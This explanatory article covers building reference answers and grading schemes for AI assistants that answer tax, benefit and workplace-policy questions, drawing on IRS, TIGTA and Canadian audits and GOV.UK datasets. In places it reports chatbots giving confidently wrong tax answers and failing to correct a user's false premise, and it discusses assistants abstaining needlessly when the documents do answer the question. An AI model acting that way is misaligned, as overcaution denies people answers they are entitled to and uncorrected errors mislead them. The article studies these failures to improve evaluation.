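# Writing and Grading Reference Answers for Assistants That Answer Policy Questions

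## What a reference answer is and how it is used for grading

A reference answer, or gold answer, is an answer to a test question that someone writes before the test so that a grader can compare a system's reply with it. It works like the answer key for a school exam. Governments and employers now need reference answers because people ask AI assistants about taxes, benefits and workplace rules, and whoever runs an assistant has to find out how often its replies are right.

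Many of these assistants are retrieval-grounded, which means that a language model first fetches passages from a fixed set of documents, called the knowledge base, and is instructed to answer from those passages. The knowledge base can be a government's entire website or a single staff handbook.

As an example, an invented employer wants to test an assistant that it has connected to a handbook of the second kind. The edition in force since 1 January 2026 has two sentences on parental leave: "Employees who have completed 12 months' service may take 12 weeks of parental leave. Send requests to the personnel office." It contains nothing about contractors or pay. The leave is the employer's own scheme, separate from any leave the law gives parents.

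### From question to graded reply

The developer first splits the handbook into passages, and a program converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee types "How much time can I have off with my new baby?", the program converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This lets it find the sentences on parental leave even though the question contains neither "parental" nor "leave". The language model then receives the question and the retrieved passages, with an instruction to answer only from those passages, and writes a reply.

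DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, describes the same process on a national scale, in a chatbot that answers from guidance on GOV.UK, the UK government's website. Its developers had split roughly 100,000 pages along their headings into about 700,000 passages. They also added a model that first sorts each question by type to decide how to handle it, and a final check on the tone and quality of the drafted reply. The user then sees the reply with links to the pages behind it.

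A reply can go wrong during the search or the writing. Even a careful model will write about the wrong thing if the search fetches the section on annual holidays for a question about something else, and a model given the right passage may still misread it. The grader compares the reference answer only with the final text, which is what the person acts on.

To test an assistant, people who know the rules write questions and reference answers. The assistant answers each question without seeing the reference, and a person or program grades its reply by comparing the two. One UK government team did this for an internal chatbot about impact assessments, the documents in which departments estimate what a proposed rule will cost and achieve. The team's technical lead, myndrws, recounts in *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* that economists wrote 60 questions with reference answers and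 sources. One question asked what a good assessment of the effects on small firms should include. The economists' answer was two sentences long, while the chatbot's had seven bullet points and a closing paragraph. The team often saw the automatic grader fail replies that seemed acceptable, apparently because their length differed so much from that of the reference answers.

Graders usually assess accuracy and completeness separately. A reply is accurate if what it says is true, and complete if it contains everything the person needs. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists them as separate criteria for the national chatbot. The separation is useful because a reply can be entirely true and still leave out the condition that decides the case.

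### Why policy questions are harder than trivia

Some questions have short factual answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. For example, the answer to "When was Albert Einstein born?" is 1879, no matter who asks or where they live. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) calls these "closed class" questions, and few policy questions are of this kind.

The rules depend on the person's circumstances. Before April 2026, the GOV.UK page *Unpaid parental leave* listed five conditions for taking this leave under British law. A parent had to meet all five, which covered parental responsibility, employment status, foster care, the child's age and length of service. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) attribute such layered conditions to the broad audience that a government page has to serve. Someone has to work out which conditions apply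 to each asker, and the writer of a reference answer does this once, in advance.

Without a reference answer, a grader can easily pass a reply that is correct for only some of the people who might ask. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK tax charity initiative, asked GOV.UK Chat whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to give back a winter heating payment. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the reply opened with a confident "No". That is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a small second income could reverse the answer. The reply later suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader might stop at the first line.

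The correct answer also depends on where the employee works. In Great Britain, employees have had the legal right to unpaid parental leave from their first day at work since 6 April 2026. An official Northern Ireland guide, *Parental Leave, Parental Bereavement Leave and Time Off for Dependants*, requires one year's service, and in March the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The NI Good Jobs Bill* (2026) described Northern Ireland as falling behind on day-one family rights. So in spring 2026, the answer to "Do I need a year's service?" was no in Leeds and yes in Belfast. The US government's page on *The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA)* lists different requirements: 12 months with the employer, 1,250 hours worked in the past 12 months, and 50 employees within 75 miles of the worksite. Some states add programmes with their own rules.

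Rules also change, often on a date that the government announces beforehand. The British one-year condition ended on 6 April 2026, according to *Ordinary parental leave* by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace rights. Any reference that included the condition became wrong that day. The same reform can easily cause mistakes when someone updates many references at once, because it removed the 26-week service condition for paternity leave but not for paternity pay, according to the government factsheet *Bereavement, Paternity and Unpaid Parental Leave*.

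Answers to trivia questions also go out of date, though less predictably. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular question sets and found that between 24% and 64% of the gold answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date by July 2025. One set still listed China as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these time-sensitive questions, depending on the set. These percentages are approximate, because the current answers came from an automatic search that human checkers found right about nine times in ten. Models also leaned further towards the outdated answer when a question came with an old passage attached, which matters for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. If an employer forgets to update both the handbook and the reference answers, the assistant's outdated replies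 will match the outdated references and be graded as correct.

Mistakes can also cost the asker money. When LITRG asked the national chatbot about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would be due, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. The consumer organisation Which? pointed out in May 2026 that someone who acts on a wrong chatbot answer still owes the tax and may also face a penalty.

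### One handbook, three references

Three people ask the invented employer's assistant about parental leave: an employee who mentions two years' service, an employee who does not give a length of service, and a contractor. Each needs a different reference answer, even though the handbook is the same for all of them.

| Part of the reference | Employee, two years' service | Employee, service not stated | Contractor |
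|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | You can take 12 weeks of parental leave. | If you have completed 12 months' service, you can take 12 weeks of parental leave under the handbook. | The handbook does not settle whether contractors can take parental leave. Please ask the personnel office. |
| Required facts | The person qualifies; 12 weeks | 12 weeks; 12 months' service needed | The handbook does not settle it; the personnel office can |
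| Condition | 12 months' service, which two years satisfies | 12 months' service, unknown | None available |
| Source passage | First sentence on parental leave | First sentence on parental leave | None; the author notes a search of the whole handbook |
| Valid | From 1 January 2026 until the next edition | From 1 January 2026 until the next edition | From 1 January 2026 until the next edition |
| Makes a reply wrong | "You do not qualify"; another number of weeks; "the leave is paid" | A flat yes or no; another number of weeks; "the leave is paid" | "Yes, 12 weeks"; "No, contractors cannot" |
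| Optional extras | Where to send the request; the 12-month rule | Where to send the request; an offer to help once the person gives a start date | The rule for employees, if the reply makes clear that it is for employees |

The first reference answer is nearly as simple as trivia, because the question includes the one fact the rule depends on. It is mainly useful for catching excessive caution. A reply that sends this employee to the personnel office without giving the 12 weeks is an unneeded abstention, because the documents answer the question.

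The second reference is a conditional answer, one that holds only if stated facts about the person are true. A careful author also makes clear that it is based on the handbook. An employee in Great Britain with three months' service does not qualify for the employer's scheme but has had a legal right to unpaid leave since April 2026, so "You have no right to parental leave" would be false even though it seems to follow from the handbook. The author must also decide whether to accept a reply that only asks for the length of service. One reason to accept it is that answering straight away can misread what the person needs, as Pete Kowalczyk reports in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*. His team in the UK government read the conversation logs of an assistant connected to GOV.UK. In a test with a single reply per question, though, requiring the conditional answer is safer because it gives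 the employee something usable.

The correct reply to the contractor combines an abstention, which declines to answer because the assistant lacks the information, with a referral, which sends the person to someone who can answer. (Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than missing documents.) The handbook sentence begins with "Employees", but that does not justify answering "no". The GOV.UK page on the legal right expressly excludes contractors, but it adds that employers can choose to offer leave to people who do not qualify, and it directs readers to the staff handbook to find out. This employer's handbook does not settle whether contractors get leave, so neither "yes" nor "no" has support. If the reply also explains what employees get, it becomes a partial answer, which gives what the documents support and names what they leave open.

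The source passage lets a second person check the reference, and the date shows when to check it again. *Clarify-Then-Search*, a 2026 paper on testing search assistants, gives a language model similar rules for drafting references. Every fact must carry the identifier of its source. Parts of the question that the sources support go on a list of things a reply must cover, and the rest go on a list of missing evidence. Each fact gets a weight from 3 for essential to 1 for supplementary.

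A reference answer may also need to list false statements made in the question. When Which? asked chatbots in 2025 how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to correct the figure, although the yearly limit on these tax-free savings accounts is £20,000. Similarly, if someone asks "How do I book my 16 weeks?" and the handbook gives a different number, a reply that explains the booking without correcting the number should fail.

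### Four ways of grading, and how to count

The cheapest grading method to run is word matching, in which a program measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the reply. A wrong reply can easily score well. For example, "You cannot take 12 weeks of parental leave" shares almost every word with the correct answer.

Counting facts avoids this. The grader breaks the reference into single facts and looks for each one in the reply, in whatever wording.

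In model-graded rubric scoring, a language model called the judge model grades a reply against a rubric, which is the reference answer broken into separate criteria that the reply passes or fails. Some designs use a scale instead. *RARE* (2025) uses one from 5 (the answer matches every fact in the source passage) to 1 (the answer contradicts or ignores the passage).

The fourth method is grading by a human expert, who can notice an error that nobody foresaw when writing the reference but is slow and costly.

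Writing references takes time. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) found that an expert took about two and a half hours to list the facts for one broad question, and about an hour when editing a model's draft. They also compared fully automatic grading with grading in which people edited the fact lists and checked the replies. The two methods' rankings of whole systems had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. For rankings on individual questions, the average score was 0.49. A purely automatic grader may therefore be good enough to choose between two assistants but a poor guide to whether a particular employee got a good reply.

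Graders who count facts can calculate recall, the share of the required facts that appear in the reply, and precision, the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports. In Voorhees's worked example, a reply to the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" contained two of the three facts the grader had marked as vital, so its recall was 2/3. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) illustrates precision with the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879", which splits into three statements. Only the year is right, so precision is 1/3.

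The reference for the employee who gave no length of service has two required facts. If the assistant replies, "Parental leave lasts 12 weeks," its single claim is correct, so precision is 1/1, but recall is 1/2 because the service condition is missing. If it instead replies, "After 12 months' service you can take 12 weeks of parental leave, on full pay. Send your request to the personnel office," it includes both required facts, so recall is 2/2. This reply makes four claims, but the grader doesn't count the one about the personnel office because it is on the list of extras. Of the other three, only the claim about full pay is unsupported, so precision is 2/3.

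Leaving extras out follows Voorhees, who wanted systems to neither gain nor lose credit for true but inessential facts. She measured recall over the vital facts alone. Her graders could not practically count every claim in a reply, so she used length as a rough substitute for precision, allowing 100 characters for each correct fact, vital or not, and marking down replies that ran over. Language models have since made it practical to count claims. This has made the list of extras more important, because any true claim that the author did not foresee counts against precision as if it were false. Majithia and colleagues found that models' replies to questions about UK government services contained, on average, between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers.

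Many tests combine the two numbers into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The short reply about parental leave scores 0.67 and the longer one scores 0.80, even though the longer one says the leave is on full pay, which the handbook doesn't support. An employee who relied on that reply might take three months off without wages. A separate list of statements that make a reply wrong prevents this. If "on full pay" is on the list, a grader can fail the reply whatever its F1 score.

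## Test calls to tax agencies in the United States and Canada

Tax agencies ran into most of these grading problems long before chatbots existed, when they checked whether their telephone helplines gave correct advice. They usually did this with test calls, in which a caller posing as a taxpayer asks an adviser a prepared question and marks the reply against an answer that specialists wrote beforehand. The test works the same way as the one for the parental leave assistant, except that the advisers are human.

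### The answer key of 1989

In 1988 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, each tested the IRS helpline. GAO scored 64% of the answers as correct. The IRS used its own questions and scored more than 70% as correct. A House subcommittee then encouraged the two to develop one test for the 1989 tax season, with the IRS making the calls and GAO checking them.

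GAO's *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (1990) explains that GAO and the IRS agreed in advance on 62 questions about individual income tax and on which replies would pass. A reply passed as "correct" if it met the minimum the IRS expected of its advisers, and as "correct and complete" if it went beyond that. Any other reply was graded incorrect, meaning that it could lead the taxpayer to a wrong result on the tax return.

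For 48 of the 62 questions, the answer key required the adviser to ask the caller for more information. It called for one question in 29 cases, two in 16 and three in 3. GAO reasoned that people who phone a tax helpline usually don't know which facts matter, so they leave them out, and an adviser who lacks those facts can't be sure that the answer applies to the caller. To pass, the adviser therefore had to ask for the facts or give a conditional answer.

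GAO published two of the questions with their answer keys, after agreeing with the IRS not to reuse them in 1990. They are paraphrased below.

| | Couple working in Germany | Father who lost his job |
|---|---|---|
| Question | We are selling our home in the US and have heard that we must replace it within two years. Is there a way around that? | My father earned a small wage last year and then drew unemployment benefit. Does he have to file a tax return? |
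| Facts the caller holds in reserve | They have been abroad for six months, will stay about three years and have not rented out the house | He is single and under 65, has no dependants or other income, and nobody can claim him as a dependant |
| What the adviser must ask | Nothing | How much benefit he received; his age; his filing status |
| Needed for "correct" | The limit is four years from the sale, and they must also move into the new home within those four years | Yes, he must file, with at least one of two reasons: the benefit is taxable, or his total income is above the filing threshold |
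| Added for "correct and complete" | The IRS publication on selling a home | Both reasons |

The father's wages alone were below the $4,950 threshold, and the taxable benefit took him over it. If an adviser said, "Yes, he must file, because unemployment benefit is taxable," without asking how old he was, the reply would be true of this father but would still fail. The adviser might well have said the same about a man of 70, whose threshold could be different. Requiring advisers to ask the questions catches those who are right by luck, but it also fails some replies that the caller could safely have used.

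A conditional answer gives the same information without requiring any questions: "A single man under 65 must file if his total income, including unemployment benefit, is above $4,950."

Over 11 weeks from 6 February 1989, eight IRS employees completed 14,876 anonymous calls to 29 telephone sites. They scored 9,342 of the replies (62.8%) as correct. Accuracy was lowest on capital gains, at 44.9%, and ranged from 59.8% to 68.3% in the other six areas of tax law.

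### When two people score the same call

GAO staff listened in on a random sample of the calls and scored them independently. They had planned to monitor 830 calls but lost 244 to scheduling changes, calls that did not get through and faulty equipment. They excluded nine more because the IRS caller had strayed from the script in a way that affected the outcome, for instance by giving the adviser information that led to the answer. That left 577 calls with two scores each.

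The two scorers disagreed on 60 of them, or about 10%. GAO passed a reply that the IRS caller had failed in 38 cases, and the reverse happened in 22. The IRS callers were, if anything, slightly harder on their own colleagues than the auditors were. Most disagreements concerned advisers who came close to the agreed wording without matching it, so the scorer had to decide whether it was close enough.

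The disagreements went in both directions, so they nearly cancelled out in the total. After weighting, GAO's pass rate for the sample was 67.2% and the IRS's was 65.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GAO concluded that Congress could rely on the overall figure of 62.8%.

The scores are less reliable for a single call. Two scorers who each pass about two thirds of calls would agree on about 56% of them even if they scored at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is about 0.77. That is high, but even trained staff with an answer key that listed every required point disagreed on one call in ten. This level of agreement is a useful comparison for tests such as Public Benefits Bench, where the two scorers are a judge model and a human expert.

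### The quarrel over "right" answers

About two weeks into the survey, the IRS decided that the agreed standard was too harsh on some questions. Advisers were giving answers that it considered "not wrong" but that fell short of the minimum for "correct". It created a third category, "right", for these answers and proposed to count them with the two passing grades when it reported its accuracy.

GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989), a summary of its testimony to Congress that March, notes that the IRS was reporting an error rate of 30.8%. By the agreed standard, the rate for the whole season was 37.2%. The new category explains only part of the gap, because the IRS had also based its figure on only 29 of the 62 questions and on the first weeks of calls.

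The IRS and GAO disagreed, for example, about how to grade answers on selling a home. At the time, a taxpayer could put off paying capital gains tax on the sale of a main home by buying another and moving into it within a set period. Some advisers gave the period for buying but did not mention moving in. The IRS wanted to count this as "right". Its officials argued that such advice would not necessarily lead anyone to file an inaccurate return, and that it would be unfair to let Congress and the public think that advisers were giving wrong answers. GAO replied that the answer was incomplete and potentially misleading, because a taxpayer who bought in time but missed the deadline for moving in could not put off the tax.

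GAO had the stronger argument about which answers should pass. The omission would not harm many callers, because people who buy a home generally move into it. But the couple in Germany expected to be abroad for about three years, and they could easily have bought a house within the four years and left it empty or rented it out. They would then have failed the condition that the answer left out.

The IRS still had a reasonable objection to the word "incorrect", because the agreed scale put an adviser who invented a rule in the same category as one who stated a true rule but left out half of it. Reporting incomplete answers separately would have addressed this complaint without raising the pass rate. But after it had begun to see the results, the IRS proposed counting them as passes. GAO thought this raised questions about the integrity of the test. In July the IRS gave way and said that for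 1990 it would report only rates based on criteria both sides had accepted.

### Handing over a booklet and handing over the question

A reply can also contain no answer. Congress ordered the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, to test all of the IRS's roughly 400 walk-in offices, and TIGTA had to decide how to score such replies. Its auditors visited anonymously and asked questions that the staff should have been trained to answer. TIGTA's *Trends in Customer Service in the Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (2003) gives the results for the second half of 2002, when auditors asked 332 questions.

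| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 148 | 45% |
| Correct but incomplete | 41 | 12% |
| Incorrect | 92 | 28% |
| Visitor sent to a publication | 40 | 12% |
| Service denied | 10 | 3% |
| Referred to another employee | 1 | under 1% |

TIGTA added the first two rows and reported 57% as correct. "Correct but incomplete" meant that the employee gave the right answer without asking all the required questions. Many of these replies would have failed under the 1989 rules. If all of them had, the figure would have been 45%.

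In the 40 cases in the fourth row, the employee named or handed over an IRS publication and generally told the visitor to look up the answer. TIGTA kept these in the total, so they lowered the accuracy rate as much as wrong answers did. In its responses to the reports, the IRS repeatedly objected to counting these cases and denials of service this way. Its position has some merit, since an employee who hands over a booklet has told the visitor nothing false. Without the publications, the denials and the single referral, 189 of 281 answers were correct, or 67%. The 57% is a visitor's chance of leaving with a correct answer, and the 67% is the chance that an answer, once given, was correct. An agency that published only the higher figure could improve it by handing out more booklets when questions looked difficult.

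Many of the booklets seem to have been unneeded abstentions. Of the 40 cases, 18 fell around lunchtime or near the end of the day, which suggests that some employees were short of time rather than knowledge. The IRS then adopted a policy of zero tolerance for the practice. In January and February 2003, employees sent visitors to publications on 4% of questions, down from 24% in the same months of 2002. Correct answers rose from 46% to 68%, while incorrect ones fell only from 29% to 27%, so when employees stopped handing over booklets, they mostly gave correct answers instead. The improvement can't be attributed to the policy alone, because the IRS had also retrained its staff and told them to consult reference materials while answering.

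Consulting the materials seems to have helped too. In the second half of 2002, employees who used the tax instructions or a publication were correct on 69% of questions, compared with 40% for those who did not. Much of this gap comes from the booklets and denials, which were far more common in the second group. Among employees who answered the question themselves, the rates were about 72% and 58%.

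TIGTA also found that when employees asked every relevant question, 41 of 43 answers were correct, and when they asked none, 0 of 44 were. The zero is less striking than it looks because TIGTA did not separate actual answers from cases where an employee turned the visitor away or pointed to a booklet, and employees had little reason to ask anything in those cases. Still, employees often left out relevant questions. On 86 of 106 questions about a tax credit for low earners, they did not ask whether the auditor had a valid Social Security number, which a person needs to claim the credit.

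In a proper referral, somebody took responsibility for getting the visitor an answer later, and the IRS required this for some questions. Its guidelines listed the topics that walk-in staff had been trained on. If a visitor asked about anything else, the employee had to offer to phone the IRS helpline on the visitor's behalf or to send the question in writing to a specialist, who would reply within 15 business days.

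To test this rule, auditors asked 44 questions that the employees' training did not cover. According to TIGTA's *Progress Was Made to Provide Taxpayers With Correct Answers* (2003), employees referred 9 properly, pointed the visitor to a publication for 14, and answered the other 21 themselves. Fifteen of those answers were correct, but TIGTA still counted these as failures to follow the procedure.

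The rule may seem perverse, because on this small sample employees did about as well on topics they had never been taught. They answered 15 of 21 such questions correctly (71%), compared with 72% of questions within their training during the same two months. The reason for the rule is that visitors cannot tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. But following it would have meant that the 15 people who got correct answers had to make another call or wait up to three weeks. Whether the rule is worth that delay depends on how often untrained staff are right and how serious an error would be. Anyone who writes "refer this question" as a reference answer is making a judgment about both, and should therefore decide in advance whether a correct answer from an assistant that should have referred the question is a pass, a failure or something to record separately. The partial answers that GOV.UK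 Chat gives to the public raise a similar difficulty.

### Recordings in place of test questions

TIGTA's recent audits of the telephone lines use recordings of real calls instead of test calls. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), published in June, auditors listened to 200 calls from February to May 2025 and found poor service in 52. Of those, 22 were dropped, disconnected or not transferred, 20 had long holds, 14 included inaccurate information and 7 lacked courtesy. Some calls had more than one of these faults.

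The broad category "inaccurate information" included calls in which the employee asked too few questions to understand the problem, as in 1989, and calls in which the employee transferred the taxpayer to the wrong department instead of dealing with the issue. It is reasonable to count a wrong transfer as an error of substance, because the caller ends up in another queue with no answer.

The 2026 figure of 7% (14 of 200 calls) isn't comparable with the 2002 results, in which 28% of answers were incorrect and another 15% of questions got no answer. In 2002 the auditors chose questions of tax law. The 2026 recordings came from five lines on which people mostly discuss their own affairs, such as a balance due, a refund or a stolen identity, and the employee can often read the answer off the caller's account. The 7% also isn't an estimate for all calls to the five lines, because TIGTA deliberately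 oversampled the smaller ones.

Recordings capture the questions people really ask. But each caller's facts are different, so the auditor has no prepared answer key, and the same question is not put to many employees. TIGTA's other recent work on the telephone lines does not make up for these limitations, because a review published in October 2025 judged only professionalism, and another, under way in June 2026, concerned waiting times and whether callers could reach a person.

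### How Canada arrived at both 17% and 94%

Canada's auditor general used both test calls and recordings in the same audit, and the two sets of results differed so much that politicians argued about them for weeks. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency, which handles both taxes and benefits, and asked general questions that were not about anyone's account. They also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each of three areas. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, scores accuracy and completeness separately. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy and the second is completeness.

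| Area | Test calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls about an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% / 17% | 50% / 38% | 93% / 86% |
| Benefits | 56% / 33% | 89% / 89% | 98% / 90% |
| Business taxes | 54% / 31% | 80% / 80% | 71% / 61% |

The Canada Revenue Agency's briefing for a parliamentary hearing that October, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), states that its evaluators had reviewed more than 130,000 calls in the previous financial year and found 94% accuracy, a much better figure than the audit's. The agency accepted the audit's findings but said 167 calls was "a small sample size".

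Both sides of the political argument then applied the numbers too broadly. *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, on openparliament.ca, records an opposition member saying that callers got incorrect information four times out of five. That was true of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes, but about 80% of the calls that agents answer concern a specific account. If agents are right on 93% of those calls and 17% of the rest, they are right about 78% of the time overall.

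The agency's commissioner told the same hearing that the auditor had "confirmed" its higher accuracy rate for calls about accounts. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opening Statement before the Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2025) does describe accuracy as much higher on those calls. The recordings support the commissioner's claim for individual taxes and benefits, but for business taxes the auditors found 71% accuracy, well below 94%.

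In December the minister responsible for the agency again raised the sample size, saying in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2025) that he would take the agency's 100,000 reviews over 167 calls any day. But the number of calls can't explain the difference between the auditors' results and the agency's. The auditors did not publish how many calls they made in each area. If they made about 55 on individual taxes, the true rate for those questions, allowing for chance, would be between 9% and 29%, far below 94%. The agency's reviews mostly cover account calls, so adding more of them would reveal little about general questions.

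A more serious weakness is that the auditors asked the agents at most five questions. Repeating a question to dozens of agents shows how well they answer that question, but very little about how well they would answer another. In TIGTA's 2002 results, auditors got correct answers to all 17 of their questions about child support but to only 10 of 32 about education credits. Accuracy for the same workforce in the same six months would therefore have been 100% or 31%, depending on which of the two topics was tested. The Canadian 17% may reflect one or two questions that agents nearly always got wrong.

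The recordings provide a partial check because the public chose the questions. General questions about individual taxes again had the worst result, at 50%. But if about a fifth of the recordings were general, that figure is based on about ten calls, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The result supports the conclusion that agents are weak on general tax questions, but it is too imprecise to show how weak they are.

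Outsiders can't judge whether the test questions were fair, because the auditor has not released them. The Western Standard reported that her office declined to, saying only that it had already included everything it could share. Her predecessor had published sample questions from a similar audit in 2017. One was about when interest starts to run on an initial tax assessment, and another was about when a parent must report a change in marital status for child benefit. An auditor who wants to reuse questions has a reason to keep them secret, since the agency could otherwise coach its staff on them. GAO and the IRS dealt with this in 1990 by publishing two questions and retiring them.

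The scoring standard also affects the result, even for the same calls. The Canadian auditors rescored 51 calls that the agency's evaluators had scored. The agency had used a single mark for "accurate and complete", while the auditors marked accuracy and completeness separately.

| Area | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
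| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The percentages fit a split of 31, 10 and 10 calls. If that split is right, the agency passed 45 of the 51 calls, while the auditors found 43 accurate but only 34 complete. The two sides nearly agreed on accuracy and differed mainly over what the agents had left out, as the IRS and GAO had in 1989. For one call, the evaluator checked only one of the agent's answers and marked the call as accurate, although the others were wrong.

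The agency gave its staff little incentive to answer accurately and completely. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%. The agency promised to revise its evaluation system by September 2026 to put more weight on accurate and complete answers.

### Six questions for a chatbot

The Canadian auditors also tested Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website. They asked it six questions, two from each area, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly. The auditors described Charlie's replies as brief, with little context.

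The official chatbot, Charlie, may have been worse than the public tools, but six questions are too few to establish it. Charlie answered two of the six correctly, so the usual 95% range for its true accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%. The public tools answered five correctly, so their range runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. The two ranges overlap by more than 40 percentage points.

A direct comparison is a little more precise, because both sides faced the same questions. Only questions that one side got right and the other got wrong can tell them apart, and scores of two and five require at least three of these. The clearest result the scores allow is exactly three, all in favour of the public tools. If the two sides were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and three tosses come out the same way one time in four, so a gap this large would not be surprising.

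For comparison, the agency says that its generative AI chatbot answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. Estimating the accuracy of such a service to within ten percentage points takes about 100 questions, and to within five points nearly 400. The questions have to be different from one another and drawn from the range that people ask, or the result will have the same weakness as the 17% figure.

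## Two sets of questions and answers built from UK government web pages

The Canadian auditors asked at most five different questions, too few to show how well agents handle tax questions in general. A government website could supply thousands, because nearly every page contains the answer to some question. Two research teams have built large sets of questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages. One team paid people to write them, and the other used a language model.

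### ConditionalQA: the conditions are part of the answer

For *ConditionalQA*, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) wanted questions from people who did not already know the answers, so they showed online workers in the UK only a page's section headings and opening section. Each worker invented a situation and wrote a question about it. Other workers, trained one-on-one, then read the whole page and recorded every answer that might apply, along with any condition that the situation left open. The set has 3,427 questions, and 803 of them have at least one conditional answer.

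In one example, Ann's husband has died, and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. As his wife, she meets the rule about the applicant's relationship with the deceased. But she doesn't say where the funeral will be or whether he had other close relatives in work. The reference therefore contains two answers, "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no" if the page's warning about other close relatives applies to her.

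The two conditions can both be true. If Ann is arranging a funeral in the UK and her husband's brother has a job, the reference supports both "yes" and "no". The format attaches conditions to each answer separately and cannot record that one rule overrides another, which a plain English sentence could do.

To score a reply, a program gives each reference answer 1 point if the system produced it and 0 if not. It multiplies the point value by the F1 score of the conditions, which compares the passages the system picked with those the workers picked. It then averages the results over the reference answers. A system that gives more answers than the reference contains loses part of its score. The scores for Ann's question are as follows.

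| System's output | Answers only | Answers with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", no condition | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Yes", if the funeral is in the UK | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Yes", with that condition and one that is not needed | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both answers, each with its condition | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This scoring is strict about missing conditions, yet the best systems of 2021 got their top overall scores by never giving a condition. About 72% of the questions have only unconditional answers, and a system that adds any condition to those scores zero. A system that is bad at recognising conditions therefore does best by leaving them out. The leading system scored 35.0 out of 100 overall but 4.7 on the questions with conditional answers. Anyone who builds a similar test should report the conditional questions separately, because a system can score well overall by giving the flat "yes" that misleads people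 like Ann.

People also found the conditions hard. Annotators who answered a sample of 80 questions scored 73.3 overall and 48.3 on the conditional ones. The second figure is rough because the sample probably included only about 19 conditional questions and the annotators had little training. Researchers still use the set to test newer systems, as in *KGCaRe* (2026).

Another 149 questions, such as "Am I eligible for a tax reduction?", have no answer in their document. They arose naturally because the people asking had not read the page. A system gets full marks on these only if it gives no answer. The reference records only that abstention and does not name anyone who could help. It is also based on a single document, and another page on GOV.UK may well answer the question.

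Sun and colleagues had workers create 325 more questions by moving a condition into the situation. For example, Ann's situation might now include the fact that the funeral will be in the UK. Comparing the old and new versions shows whether a system reacts to a single fact, as does comparing the parental leave questions with and without two years' service.

### CitizenQuery-UK: a model writes the questions and the answers

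CitizenQuery-UK is more than six times as large. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit, and its partners released it in February 2026. Majithia and colleagues copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and gave it to Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each question, the model generated a fictional asker with an age group, education, job, region, household income and level of digital skill. It then generated a question that person might ask and an answer based only on the page. The team used posts from Reddit and similar forums to guide the style, since models tend to write stiffer questions than people do. After cleaning, 22,066 pairs remained, with answers averaging 499 characters.

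The invented askers are meant to make the answers specific, but their descriptions rarely include the fact that a rule depends on. The answer to the parental leave question, for example, depends on how long someone has worked for their employer, which their age, region and income don't reveal. Some askers are also implausible. One published example is a girl under 18 who needs to give an employee a tax refund and can't afford it. According to her reference answer, the refund will typically take three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if she provides bank details. Ten days is shorter than three weeks, so the model probably garbled a rule about faster payment.

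Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice. Majithia and colleagues used the checkers' comments to improve the instructions to the model, but do not report how many of the pairs were wrong. Even if all 100 had been right, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate of about 3%, or about 650 faulty pairs in the full set.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) checked their questions more thoroughly in *CIVI*, a test on government information in Canada, the United States and Australia. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 4,354 multiple-choice questions and supply the exact sentences that supported each answer, so a checker knew where to look. Two experts then reviewed every question and kept 94.1%. At the same rejection rate, CitizenQuery-UK would lose about 1,300 of its pairs. The true number could be higher or lower, because the model, format and criteria were different.

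### Why the grader never sees the web page

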